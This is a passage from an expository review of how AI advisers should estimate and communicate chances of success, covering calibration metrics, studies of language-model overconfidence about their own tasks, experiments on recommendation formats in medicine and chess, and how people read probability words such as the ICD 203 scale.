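McLaughlin and Spiess assume, as most such work does, that each person's outcome depends only on what happens in their own case. Advice from a popular AI can make this assumption false. If 50 people apply for 10 scholarships, each has a 20% chance on average. If a chatbot tells another 150 people to apply because the chance is 20%, and they all do, the average chance falls to 5%.

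Any number of appeals can succeed, but insurers could still react to a surge in them. If customers appealed 5% of the denials that KFF counted, insurers would receive more than 4 million appeals a year, about 16 times as many as in 2024. They might review each one less carefully, or pay more of the doubtful claims at the start to avoid appeals. The success rate could rise or fall, so an adviser with millions of users needs to keep updating its base rate.

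### Measuring calibration

Once enough outcomes are known, a developer can compare the stated chances with what happened. The simplest tool is a reliability table, which groups forecasts by stated probability. Here is one for 400 invented recommendations.

| Stated chance | Recommendations | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0 points |
| 70% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 20 points |
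| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size. Here it is (200 × 0 + 100 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.10) ÷ 400 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.

The Brier score measures the error of each forecast separately. It counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, squares the difference between that result and the stated probability, and averages the squares. Lower scores are better.

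Of the 100 recommendations that the adviser gave a 70% chance of success, 50 succeeded and 50 failed. Each success scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and each failure scores (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49, so the average is 0.29. If the adviser had said 50% each time, every recommendation would have scored 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the calibration gap, (0.7 − 0.5)².

This holds generally. If an adviser states the probability c for events that happen with frequency p, the average Brier score is

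p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term depends only on how uncertain the events are, and the second is the penalty for miscalibration. The expected score is therefore lowest when the adviser states the true frequency, so exaggerating can't improve it. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

A low ECE doesn't prove that forecasts are useful. In the table, 190 of the 400 recommendations succeeded, or 47.5%. An adviser that said "47.5%" every time would have an ECE of zero, but its forecasts wouldn't distinguish strong cases from weak ones. The Brier score also reflects how well forecasts make that distinction, and lower scores are better. It is 0.22 for the forecasts in the table and 0.25 for the constant forecast, even though the constant forecast is better calibrated.

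Researchers also measure discrimination directly with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

Brier scores are hard to compare across different sets of questions. If only 1% of events happen, an adviser who always says 1% scores 0.0099 without any skill. The score also doesn't reflect which errors would change the advice. Saying 40% when the chance is 30% raises the expected score by the same amount as saying 30% when the chance is 20%, but in the insurance example only the second error leads to a wrong recommendation.

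### How well models predict their own success

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that neither of the usual kinds of training requires a language model to be calibrated when it states a chance of success. One teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, and the other teaches it to give answers that people prefer. Most tests of whether models can forecast success have used the model's own work, usually programming, because a computer can check the result.

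In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

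In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row and could decline any of them. Each job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so the break-even chance of success was 50%. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and was accepting about half the jobs by the fifth offer, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its choices and roughly broke even. After repeated failures, all the models still predicted success more than half the time on average.

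According to Barkan and colleagues, the models overestimated the chances of success but made reasonable decisions given those estimates. An adviser can have the same fault, using a sound method to rank options but relying on a bad forecast.

In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 longer programming tasks and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after every step. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. The first two experiments switched that reasoning off so that models would not solve the task before giving an estimate.

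Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder programming tasks. One copy of a model tried to fix the code, and other copies estimated the chance of success. Some estimated before the work began, and others after seeing the finished fix. A third group were told to look for bugs in the fix before estimating.

| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before the work | Predicted after seeing the fix | Predicted after looking for bugs |
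|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Looking for bugs improved the models' estimates, but for these tasks each model's overall success rate was still a better predictor. The Brier scores after the bug search were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. A forecaster who gave the model's overall success rate for every task would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

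Asking several models wouldn't have exposed the problem. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Developers can correct the average error if they have past results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues fitted a formula that converts the model's stated chances into observed frequencies, which cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But the formula can't make the model better at distinguishing good fixes from bad ones. The model's AUROC was 0.58, so the corrected forecasts would mostly stay near 35%.

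More capable models may be better calibrated, at least on some tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large model near the frontier, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. The models estimated their chance of completing tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. The study then measured their success over 32 attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks completed | Overestimate, easier tasks | Overestimate, harder tasks |
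|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% easier, 62% harder | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% easier, 32% harder | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% easier, 22% harder | 38 points | 41 points |

On the easier tasks, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B failed every time. A stated chance therefore means little without a track record. Suvarna and colleagues included only one large model, so they can't establish that size or general ability caused the difference.

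Training can also improve calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model that performs household tasks in a text-based game. At each step, the model output a probability that it would eventually complete the task. Its reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is that probability and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is one minus the Brier score, so the average reward was highest when c matched the true chance of success. Four versions of the training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without making the model worse at the tasks.

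Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare, as Hathidara points out. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the model's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Always predicting 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained models scored 0.044 to 0.054. The evidence that the model could foresee success comes from the first three steps of each attempt. Among the tenth of those steps where the model was most confident, 56% to 66% led to success, up from 49% before training. Training made the model better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but not which of its attempts at the same task would fail.

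### Forecasts about a person's life or business

These four studies concern tasks that the model performs, but a claimant wants to know what an insurer will do. A model could be overconfident about the code it writes but accurate about insurers, or the reverse. No published study seems to have compared the chances of success that an AI adviser gave its users with what happened after they acted.

AI systems are already good at forecasting public events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The comparison relies on human forecasts last collected in 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more recent contest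 on the forecasting site Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

External forecasts can improve on a language model's own. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best single language model had a Brier score of 0.095 on 4,974 questions, compared with 0.076 for an external forecast that the researchers had calibrated. Combining models with the external forecast lowered the score to 0.073.

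These results may not carry over to personal advice. Forecasters of public events can draw on news, statistics and other people's forecasts, but the claimant's policy and medical records are private. The outcome also depends partly on how well the claimant follows the advice. The question also differs, because an adviser has to predict what will happen if the user acts.

Studies of start-ups come closer to a user's business, and their results are mixed. *PHBench* (2026) tests how well models predict whether a company that launches a product on the website Product Hunt will go on to raise a Series A, usually its first large round of venture capital. In the benchmark, 0.78% of companies did. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an average chance of 1.3%, which is 1.7 times the actual rate, and the newer Gemini 3 Flash gave 0.5%, which is too low. The language models also did no better than a simple statistical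 model. Even a correct average wouldn't prove that a model is calibrated, because the model could overrate weak companies and underrate strong ones by the same amount.

*VCBench* (2025) tested nine models on profiles of 9,000 company founders, and found that models could outperform human investors at picking those who would succeed. It scored their picks, not the accuracy of stated probabilities. A model calibrated on the benchmark would tend to overestimate founders' chances in practice, because 9% of founders in the benchmark succeeded, compared with 1.9% in reality. If the share of successes is the only difference between the two groups, a founder given a 30% chance by such a model has a real chance of about 8%.

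Some outcomes may be hard for anyone to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data on US children from birth to age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, such as school suspension, health and household income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were hard to predict, and even for the most predictable ones, the complex models usually did little better than a very simple method.

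The surveys may have missed details that a user would tell an adviser, and six years is much longer than most appeals take. Language models may also extract more from the same kind of data. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained one on life histories written as text, partly to add general knowledge that the surveys lack. But if Cantrell and colleagues are right about how much can be learned from such information, a well-calibrated adviser would give most people a chance close to the base rate, and would rarely give someone a 90% chance of something that happens to half the people in their position.

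## Showing one recommendation, several options or predicted outcomes

An adviser that has ranked the options and estimated their chances of success must still decide how much of this to show the user. It can recommend one action, rank several, warn against the bad ones, predict each option's outcome, or only alert the user that a decision needs attention. Each of these formats leaves the user to guess at least one of the three claims.

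| Format | Permissible? | Best available? | Chance of success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Implied | Shown | Hidden |
| Ranked list | Implied for each option listed | Shown, but not by how much | Hidden |
| Options to avoid | Unclear | Shows only what isn't best | Hidden |
| Predicted outcome for every option | Hidden | Left to the user | Shown, if given as a probability |
| Alert | Hidden | Hidden | A hint at most |

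A warning to "avoid" an action does not make clear whether the action is not allowed or just won't work. An adviser could tell the claimant to avoid altering the invoice, which is fraud, and to avoid appealing after the deadline, which is useless.

Predicted outcomes can mislead in two ways. A table ranking every option by its chance of success would put the altered invoice above the appeal unless the adviser removed the invoice option first. An average such as "Predicted result of appealing: $4,500" also leaves out the chance of success, and no claimant will receive that amount.

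### Sepsis advice that was often wrong

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compares three formats for AI advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure that sepsis causes with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, and they often disagree about how much of each to give.

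One AI model finds 100 similar past patients, calculates how many died in hospital under each of 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest death rate. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored better overall than the treating doctors' decisions. The advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, so the overall score was a poor guide to the model's performance in the cases where doctors most wanted help.

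The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six complex cases drawn from real patients, with 14 to 16 possible treatments for each. Some physicians saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw one to three options to avoid. Everyone also decided one case without advice. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every treatment without seeing the model's output. A decision counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case.

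| Format | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The single recommendation did not do significantly better than the options to consider (p = 0.14) or no advice at all (p = 0.077). The originally planned analysis, which compared the specialists' full seven-point ratings, found the same single significant difference, but only just (p = 0.049).

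More surprisingly, physicians did much better than the recommendations they saw. Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this to "advice adaptation", in which a recommendation that conflicts with a physician's plan prompts the physician to reconsider the case and move towards the advice without fully accepting it. For example, the model couldn't recommend conditional plans, such as giving some fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient doesn't respond. In one case, the share of physicians choosing a conditional plan close to the model's recommendation rose by 24 percentage points.

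The choices fit this account fairly well. Physicians picked the exact plan recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice. When the advice was good, they chose neighboring plans less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% against 48.7%). When the advice was poor, they seemed to choose neighboring plans more often (38.8% against 25.5%, p = 0.09), and those plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further from the recommendation.

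However, the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it rests on six cases. Moving part of the way towards bad advice helps only if the best treatment lies nearby, and would do harm if the model were badly wrong.

Physicians who saw several options did not adapt them in this way. They chose a listed plan more often whether the list was good or poor. Some also found the lists confusing, and one wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." The list may have been accurate, since a model can be unable to rank one of two opposite treatments above the other. But it gave the doctor no basis for choosing between them, such as a test result that would favor one. Of the physicians shown options to avoid, 23 said they would rather see what to do.

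The recommendation display also mixed two of the three claims. It labeled the chosen plan "low risk of mortality (compared to other treatments)". That label would be accurate for a treatment with a 40% risk of death if all the others had a 50% risk, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the risk itself is low.

### Recommendations compared with information and alerts

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* tested whether a recommendation adds anything to well-organized information. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 medical providers to decide, against a countdown clock, whether badly injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no support. In others, a display collected the patient's vital signs and examination findings. In the rest, the display also gave risk predictions and recommendations, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong.

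Information with recommendations multiplied the odds of a correct decision (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 1.80 compared with no support. Information alone did not significantly beat no support. However, the two displays did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.15), so these results do not show that adding recommendations helped.

The timing of the recommendations is another reason for doubt. They appeared only at the end of each case, and in about a third of decisions the provider had already answered and moved on. Final answers given before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition, compared with 55% with information alone, although the displays had been the same until then. Part of that gap may be due to providers who corrected early mistakes after seeing the recommendation, since their first answers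 no longer counted as final. But only 15 decisions changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation appeared.

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, came closer to isolating the effect of format. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Some saw a prescriptive recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw a descriptive flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Under those instructions, both messages implied the same action.

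People responded very differently to the recommendation and the flag. A recommendation to call the police multiplied participants' odds of doing so by 2.7 to 3.8. The flag had a significant effect only on clinicians who saw an unbiased model, multiplying their odds by about 1.6.

The researchers trained another version of the model to recommend calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Participants showed no such bias without advice. With the biased recommendations, non-experts' odds of calling the police were 55% higher for African-American men than for white men, and 72% higher for men described as Muslim. The recommendations swayed clinicians to a similar degree. The biased flags produced no significant disparity among non-experts or clinicians.

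Adam and colleagues rightly conclude that descriptive flags leave people room to use their own judgement. But non-experts hardly responded to these flags even when the model was unbiased, so the flags that protected them from bad advice would also have kept them from benefiting from good advice. The experiment could not measure this loss because it didn't score decisions as right or wrong.

Alerts worked better in chess, where the adviser is almost always right. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) recruited about 300 players, from amateurs to masters, for full games in which an AI system sometimes revealed the best move at a critical moment or only warned that the position was important. Both kinds of help improved on playing alone, and revealing the best move helped more with the immediate move. But afterwards, players who had been given a move played worse and took longer to decide, while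 players who had been warned played better. Experts got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the warning alone, and novices got less.

Poulidis and colleagues call the decline the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort. One player quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

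Another possible explanation is that the best move under perfect play can lead to a position the player can't handle, which also affects what "best available" should mean. A chess engine picks the move *a* with the highest Q\*(*a*), the expected result if perfect play follows. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a model on human games to predict how players of a given rating will continue. Its system picks the move with the highest Q<sub>H</sub>(*a*), the expected result if this human plays on. In a study with 20 players and 600 games, these moves improved the results of weak and average players and did as well as the engine's moves for strong players.

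The same reasoning applies to an insurance appeal. Suppose an elaborate appeal wins 40% of the time if the claimant meets every deadline, but only 18% of the time once the adviser accounts for missed deadlines. A simple appeal costs the same and wins 30% of the time. The adviser should recommend the simple appeal, because 30% is above the break-even chance of 22.5% and 18% is below it.

### Short lists and too many choices

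Designers often limit the number of options because they fear that people will otherwise fail to decide. A well-known experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir seemed to justify this. When doctors could add one drug to an existing plan, 47% did so, but when they could choose between two drugs, only 28% added either.

Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 US physicians two cases, one about a patient with hip pain whom the physician planned to refer to a surgeon, the other about a patient asking for more opioids for back pain. Physicians chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when they saw one anti-inflammatory drug, and in 62% when they saw two or more. Showing three or four instead of two made no further difference.

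This is good evidence that a few options don't keep doctors from deciding, but it doesn't show that they choose better, because the researchers had made the drugs about equally suitable and told participants that there was no single right answer. That may also explain why these doctors coped and some of the sepsis physicians did not. Choosing between two similar painkillers is easier than choosing between opposite treatments, such as giving more fluid and giving a diuretic.

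A list of options can help more if its length depends on how close the options are in quality. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 online participants played a game of putting out a spreading forest fire one square at a time. An AI system scored every burning square and blocked those that scored too far below the best one, so players had little or no choice when one square was clearly best and could pick among several when the scores were close. At the best setting, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and 2% better than the AI system alone.

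An adviser could apply the same rule to the claimant. If it lists every option within $1,000 of the best, it would show the $1,500 appeal (worth $4,500 on average) and the appeal written without help ($3,900), but leave out the $3,000 offer. Unlike in the game, the claimant could still choose an option that isn't listed. The margin is also suitable only if the claimant cares just about the average, and one who needs the rent money would want to see the offer.

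Studies of factual answers give mixed support to showing lists of options that grow when the model is uncertain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports that people were more accurate in three tasks with these lists than with lists of fixed length. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), an experiment with 600 participants, variable-length lists made people less accurate on ordinary images and more accurate on unfamiliar ones. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, found that lists worked better than a single answer but could become too long to be useful, so in some cases they gave no list and left the decision to the human expert.

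### Predicted outcomes for every option

Showing the predicted outcome of each option seems the most honest format because users can check the recommendation against the predictions, though the evidence that they do so is weak.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study in which 121 lay participants decided whether to lend money to 12 applicants. The AI system advising them was wrong about four applicants. Participants who saw only its recommendation followed the wrong advice 62.0% of the time. Those who also saw the predicted financial result of lending and of not lending followed it 70.9% of the time.

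The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and overall accuracy was about the same because people shown predicted outcomes also followed correct advice slightly more often. If the effect is real, the study's design may explain it. The model recommended whichever option had the better predicted outcome, so the predictions always agreed with the recommendation, even when both were wrong. The predictions therefore looked like evidence for the recommendation, although both came from the same calculation.

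In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), participants solved puzzles with an AI system that was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles, 60.5% of answers were correct when people saw the system's probability for every possible answer, not significantly more than when they saw only its top answer. On verbal logic questions, accuracy was 47.0% with the probabilities and 48.5% with the top answer alone, but a written explanation raised it to 72.5%. Unlike a probability, an explanation gives people reasoning they can check. These probabilities were about whether an answer was correct, and people may respond differently to the probability that an action will succeed.

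The claimant needs to know the chance of success to decide whether to risk $1,500, so an adviser should still give it. But the adviser shouldn't count on the figure to expose the adviser's mistakes. The claimant could check a forecast more easily if the adviser named its source, such as the success rate of similar appeals.

### The case for withholding a recommendation

A recommendation can distort a decision even when the user fully understands it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who faces an extra penalty, such as blame or an audit, for being wrong after ignoring advice. Suppose an unnecessary medical test does 1 unit of harm and a missed disease does 9. A doctor should skip the test if the risk of disease is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%. If the doctor would also face 10 units of blame for missing the disease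 after ignoring a recommendation to test, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 9 + 10) = 5%. A doctor who knows from examining the patient that the risk is 7% will then order a test that isn't worthwhile.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that an algorithm can reduce this distortion by returning "don't know" when it is least certain, which leaves the doctor free to use private knowledge. The sepsis physicians readily departed from the recommendations they received, but they were answering an online survey, where nobody would blame them for a death. Doctors in a real hospital might be less willing to depart from a recommendation.

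*Owning Decisions* points out that a system that recommends an action has to presuppose value judgements, which the user may not share. One of the sepsis cases was a man with metastatic cancer who wanted to go home to his family, but the model ranked his treatments only by the risk of dying in hospital. Showing predicted death rates without a recommendation would also have left out his wish to go home. *Owning Decisions* argues that descriptive systems in general don't provide neutral information either.

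The argument for giving a recommendation is that many people can't use information to make a decision without help. Even clinicians had trouble doing this in the avian influenza experiment, and a layperson with a table of probabilities would probably find it harder.

### Choosing a format

What to show depends most on how reliable the adviser is compared with the user deciding alone in the same kind of case. The neutrally instructed chatbot in the fund-choice experiment was far more reliable than unaided investors, so investors like these should get a recommendation. In the sepsis cases, the model was right less often than the doctors, so anyone who simply followed its recommendations would have done worse.

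How much harm a bad recommendation does depends on the user's expertise. Experts may be able to adapt one, as the sepsis physicians apparently did, but laypeople often can't, as the film-detail experiments showed. Experts also get more from an alert, because they know what to look for.

When the stakes are high, advice should be more reliable and people should have more time to check it, unless delay is dangerous. For someone with crushing chest pain, a list of possible causes would only delay calling an ambulance.

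| Situation | Suitable format |
|---|---|
| Delay is dangerous and the recommended action is fairly safe | One instruction |
| The adviser is more reliable than the user | One recommendation, with its chance of success and the next best option |
| The options are close, or the choice depends on the user's values | Two or three options, with what would decide between them |
| The adviser is less reliable than an expert user | An alert, or a recommendation marked as a second opinion |
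| The adviser is unreliable and the user is a layperson | No recommendation, but what information is missing and who could help |

Options to avoid work best as an addition to one of these formats, with the reason for each warning.

This rule combines results from experiments that each varied only one or two of the factors, and no one seems to have tested it as a whole. It is especially uncertain for laypeople. Of the sepsis physicians, 78% rated themselves experts in treating the condition, and the trauma and chess participants were also mostly skilled. The experiments with laypeople used games, puzzles, invented emergencies and other people's loans, in which participants had little of their own at stake. They also measured people's choices rather than how likely people thought those choices were to work.

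The claimant has weeks to decide and little idea how often appeals succeed, so the rule favors recommending the appeal, stating its 30% chance of winning, and naming the $3,000 offer as the alternative. If the adviser hasn't seen the policy, it should ask for a copy before recommending anything.

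## Wording the answer so that the three claims stay apart

An adviser that recommends the appeal and gives its 30% chance of winning can still mislead the claimant through its wording. Many everyday expressions of probability also encourage or discourage, so a forecast that uses them can sound like a second recommendation.

### How readers interpret probability words

People use the same word for very different probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, reports that people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) gives a range of 5% to 70% for "not certain". Most people don't realize how widely these readings vary.

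Some of the variation comes from politeness. A doctor who thinks a tumor is probably malignant may call it "possibly" malignant to soften the news. Patients often recognize this, but those who take the doctor literally underestimate the risk. Other words have official meanings that readers don't know. One health authority proposed calling any medical risk above 1% "high", but students and even doctors take "high risk" to mean roughly 40% to 50%.

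Words are even less precise when the outcome is an amount. *The two faces of probability* (Teigen, 2025) describes an experiment in which people saw a chart of possible costs for a highway. The chart gave a 16% chance that the cost would fall between $100 million and $110 million, yet 79% of participants called a cost in that band "likely", apparently because it was in the middle. People use "can" for the top of the range instead. When they complete "the battery can last ... hours", they tend to choose a duration that few batteries reach. An adviser who tells the claimant that an appeal "can recover $20,000" may therefore mean only that $20,000 is the most it could recover.

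Readers also combine probability words in ways the writer may not expect. If two financial analysts each call a profit "rather likely", people conclude that it is "quite likely". A chatbot that cites two articles could raise a user's hopes in this way, even if both rely on the same data.

### Words that encourage and discourage

Directionality is whether a probability phrase points the reader towards an outcome happening or not happening. For a 30% chance, an adviser could say "there's some chance that the appeal will succeed", which points towards success, or "it's doubtful that the appeal will succeed", which points towards failure.

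Researchers find a phrase's direction by asking people to finish a sentence. People mention the player's skill when they complete "she has a chance of winning the match, because", and her opponent's skill when they complete "it's uncertain that she will win, because".

These phrases also affect what people advise. Teigen and Brun (1999) told participants about Marianne, who was considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all participants who read that there was "some possibility" it would help said she should try it, but only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help said so. People take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30% to 35%. In a group given a number instead, 58% said she should try the treatment.

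All three groups received a forecast and no recommendation, but the two verbal forecasts influenced people almost as a recommendation would. Verbal forecasts are therefore a poor way to keep the claims apart. If an adviser recommends the appeal and adds that "there's a real chance", the claimant hears further encouragement. If the adviser instead adds that a win is "doubtful", the claimant may think the adviser has had second thoughts about the recommendation.

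The direction of a phrase can even affect how people judge a forecast more than the probability it conveys. Teigen invented two forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and one who said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of people thought the "not quite certain" forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when a separate group learned that the price had reached $20, two-thirds said the "possible" forecaster had been more right.

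Later experiments compared words directly with numbers. In two of them, 258 and 601 adults from Canada and the United States imagined asking a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser either called a substantial rise "unlikely" or put its chance at 20% (25% in the larger experiment). Participants then learned that they had not bought the stock and what had happened to its price.

| What the stock did | More credible adviser | Difference, 258 people | Difference, 601 people |
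|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | The one who gave a number | 0.96 standard deviations | 0.80 standard deviations |
| Fell | The one who said "unlikely" | 0.80 standard deviations | 0.46 standard deviations |

Participants seem to have heard "unlikely" as advice not to buy, and then judged the adviser by whether that advice turned out to be right. In the larger experiment, they rated "unlikely" as clearer about what to do than about the probability, and "25%" as clearer about the probability than about what to do. Whether the adviser called a rise "likely" or gave it a 70% or 75% chance made no difference to credibility, since both suggested buying.

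In four more experiments with 1,771 participants in total, people again interpreted low-probability words more pessimistically than equivalent numbers. The recommendations they inferred from the forecast statistically accounted for the difference in their decisions.

Numbers aren't perfectly neutral either. "A 30% chance of winning" gives only the chance of winning and leaves the reader to work out the 70% chance of losing. But when people complete a sentence about a team with a 30% chance of success, they give reasons for success about as often as reasons for failure, so the number draws their attention to one outcome less than most words would. Stating both percentages should reduce this effect further.

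### How language models use and read these words

Language models rank probability words in much the same order as people do, but they tend to attach higher numbers to them. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stands for, ten times per expression. The models put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with about 37% in earlier studies of people. They also put "unlikely", "improbable", "likely" and "probable" somewhat higher than people do.

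Users tend to read "unlikely" as a lower chance than the model estimated. They may therefore feel safer than the estimate justifies when a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", and be too pessimistic when it writes that an appeal is "unlikely" to win.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and later asked the model to turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 percentage points of the original on average. Four small models were off by more than 26 points, which is worse than answering "50%" every time.

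However, the models saw each expression by itself and may choose their words differently in a real conversation. The figures for people also come from studies that are decades old. Belem and colleagues, whose work Petridis and colleagues cite, found that when models interpret someone else's words, they assign a higher number to the same phrase if they already believe the statement it qualifies. A model that summarizes a lawyer's letter could therefore let its own opinion affect how it interprets the lawyer's "possible".

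Translation adds to the uncertainty. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) collected 560 AI-written answers with phrases of varying confidence in seven languages. Between seven and ten native speakers of each language judged how confident the AI seemed. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least confident phrases higher than speakers of most other languages did, and Japanese speakers rated the most confident ones lower. Averaged over all phrases, Italian speakers' estimates ran from 47% to 69%, English speakers' from 39% to 61% and Japanese speakers' from 34% to 60%.

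A model wrote the phrases separately in each language, so the Italian phrases may have been stronger. Either way, a developer can't assume that a hedge tested in English will convey the same odds in Italian or Japanese.

### The US intelligence standard

US intelligence agencies try to limit such confusion with a fixed vocabulary. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, sets it out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203. Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of two sets of seven terms, and the directive strongly encourages them not to mix the sets.

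| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

This vocabulary, like the graded terms in tax opinions, suits specialists who know the definitions. Other readers may know a different scale or none. For example, "likely" starts at 55% for US intelligence analysts, 60% for NATO and 66% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

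The bands are also too wide for many decisions. The appeal's 30% chance of success counts as "unlikely", as would 21% or 44%. The break-even chance is 22.5%, so the claimant should take the offer at 21% and appeal at 44%, but can't work out which to do from the word "unlikely" alone.

ICD 203 also separates how likely an event is from how confident analysts are in the basis for their judgment. Analysts may not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a probability. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks the rule, because a hurried reader could notice "high" or "unlikely" and miss how the two relate.

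The rule arose because senior readers' questions showed that they were confused when one sentence stated both probability and confidence, according to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI (2024) released and whose information ends in April 2019. In 2013, a senior official told analysts writing the most prominent reports to use separate statements, and ICD 203 adopted the rule in 2015. The paper gives an invented example: "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because . . ."

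Separating the sentences did not end agencies' disagreement about what a confidence level measures, partly because the same evidence determines both the probability and the confidence in it. The university's paper relies on readers' complaints and analysts' discussions rather than an experiment, so it can't show how much the separation helped.

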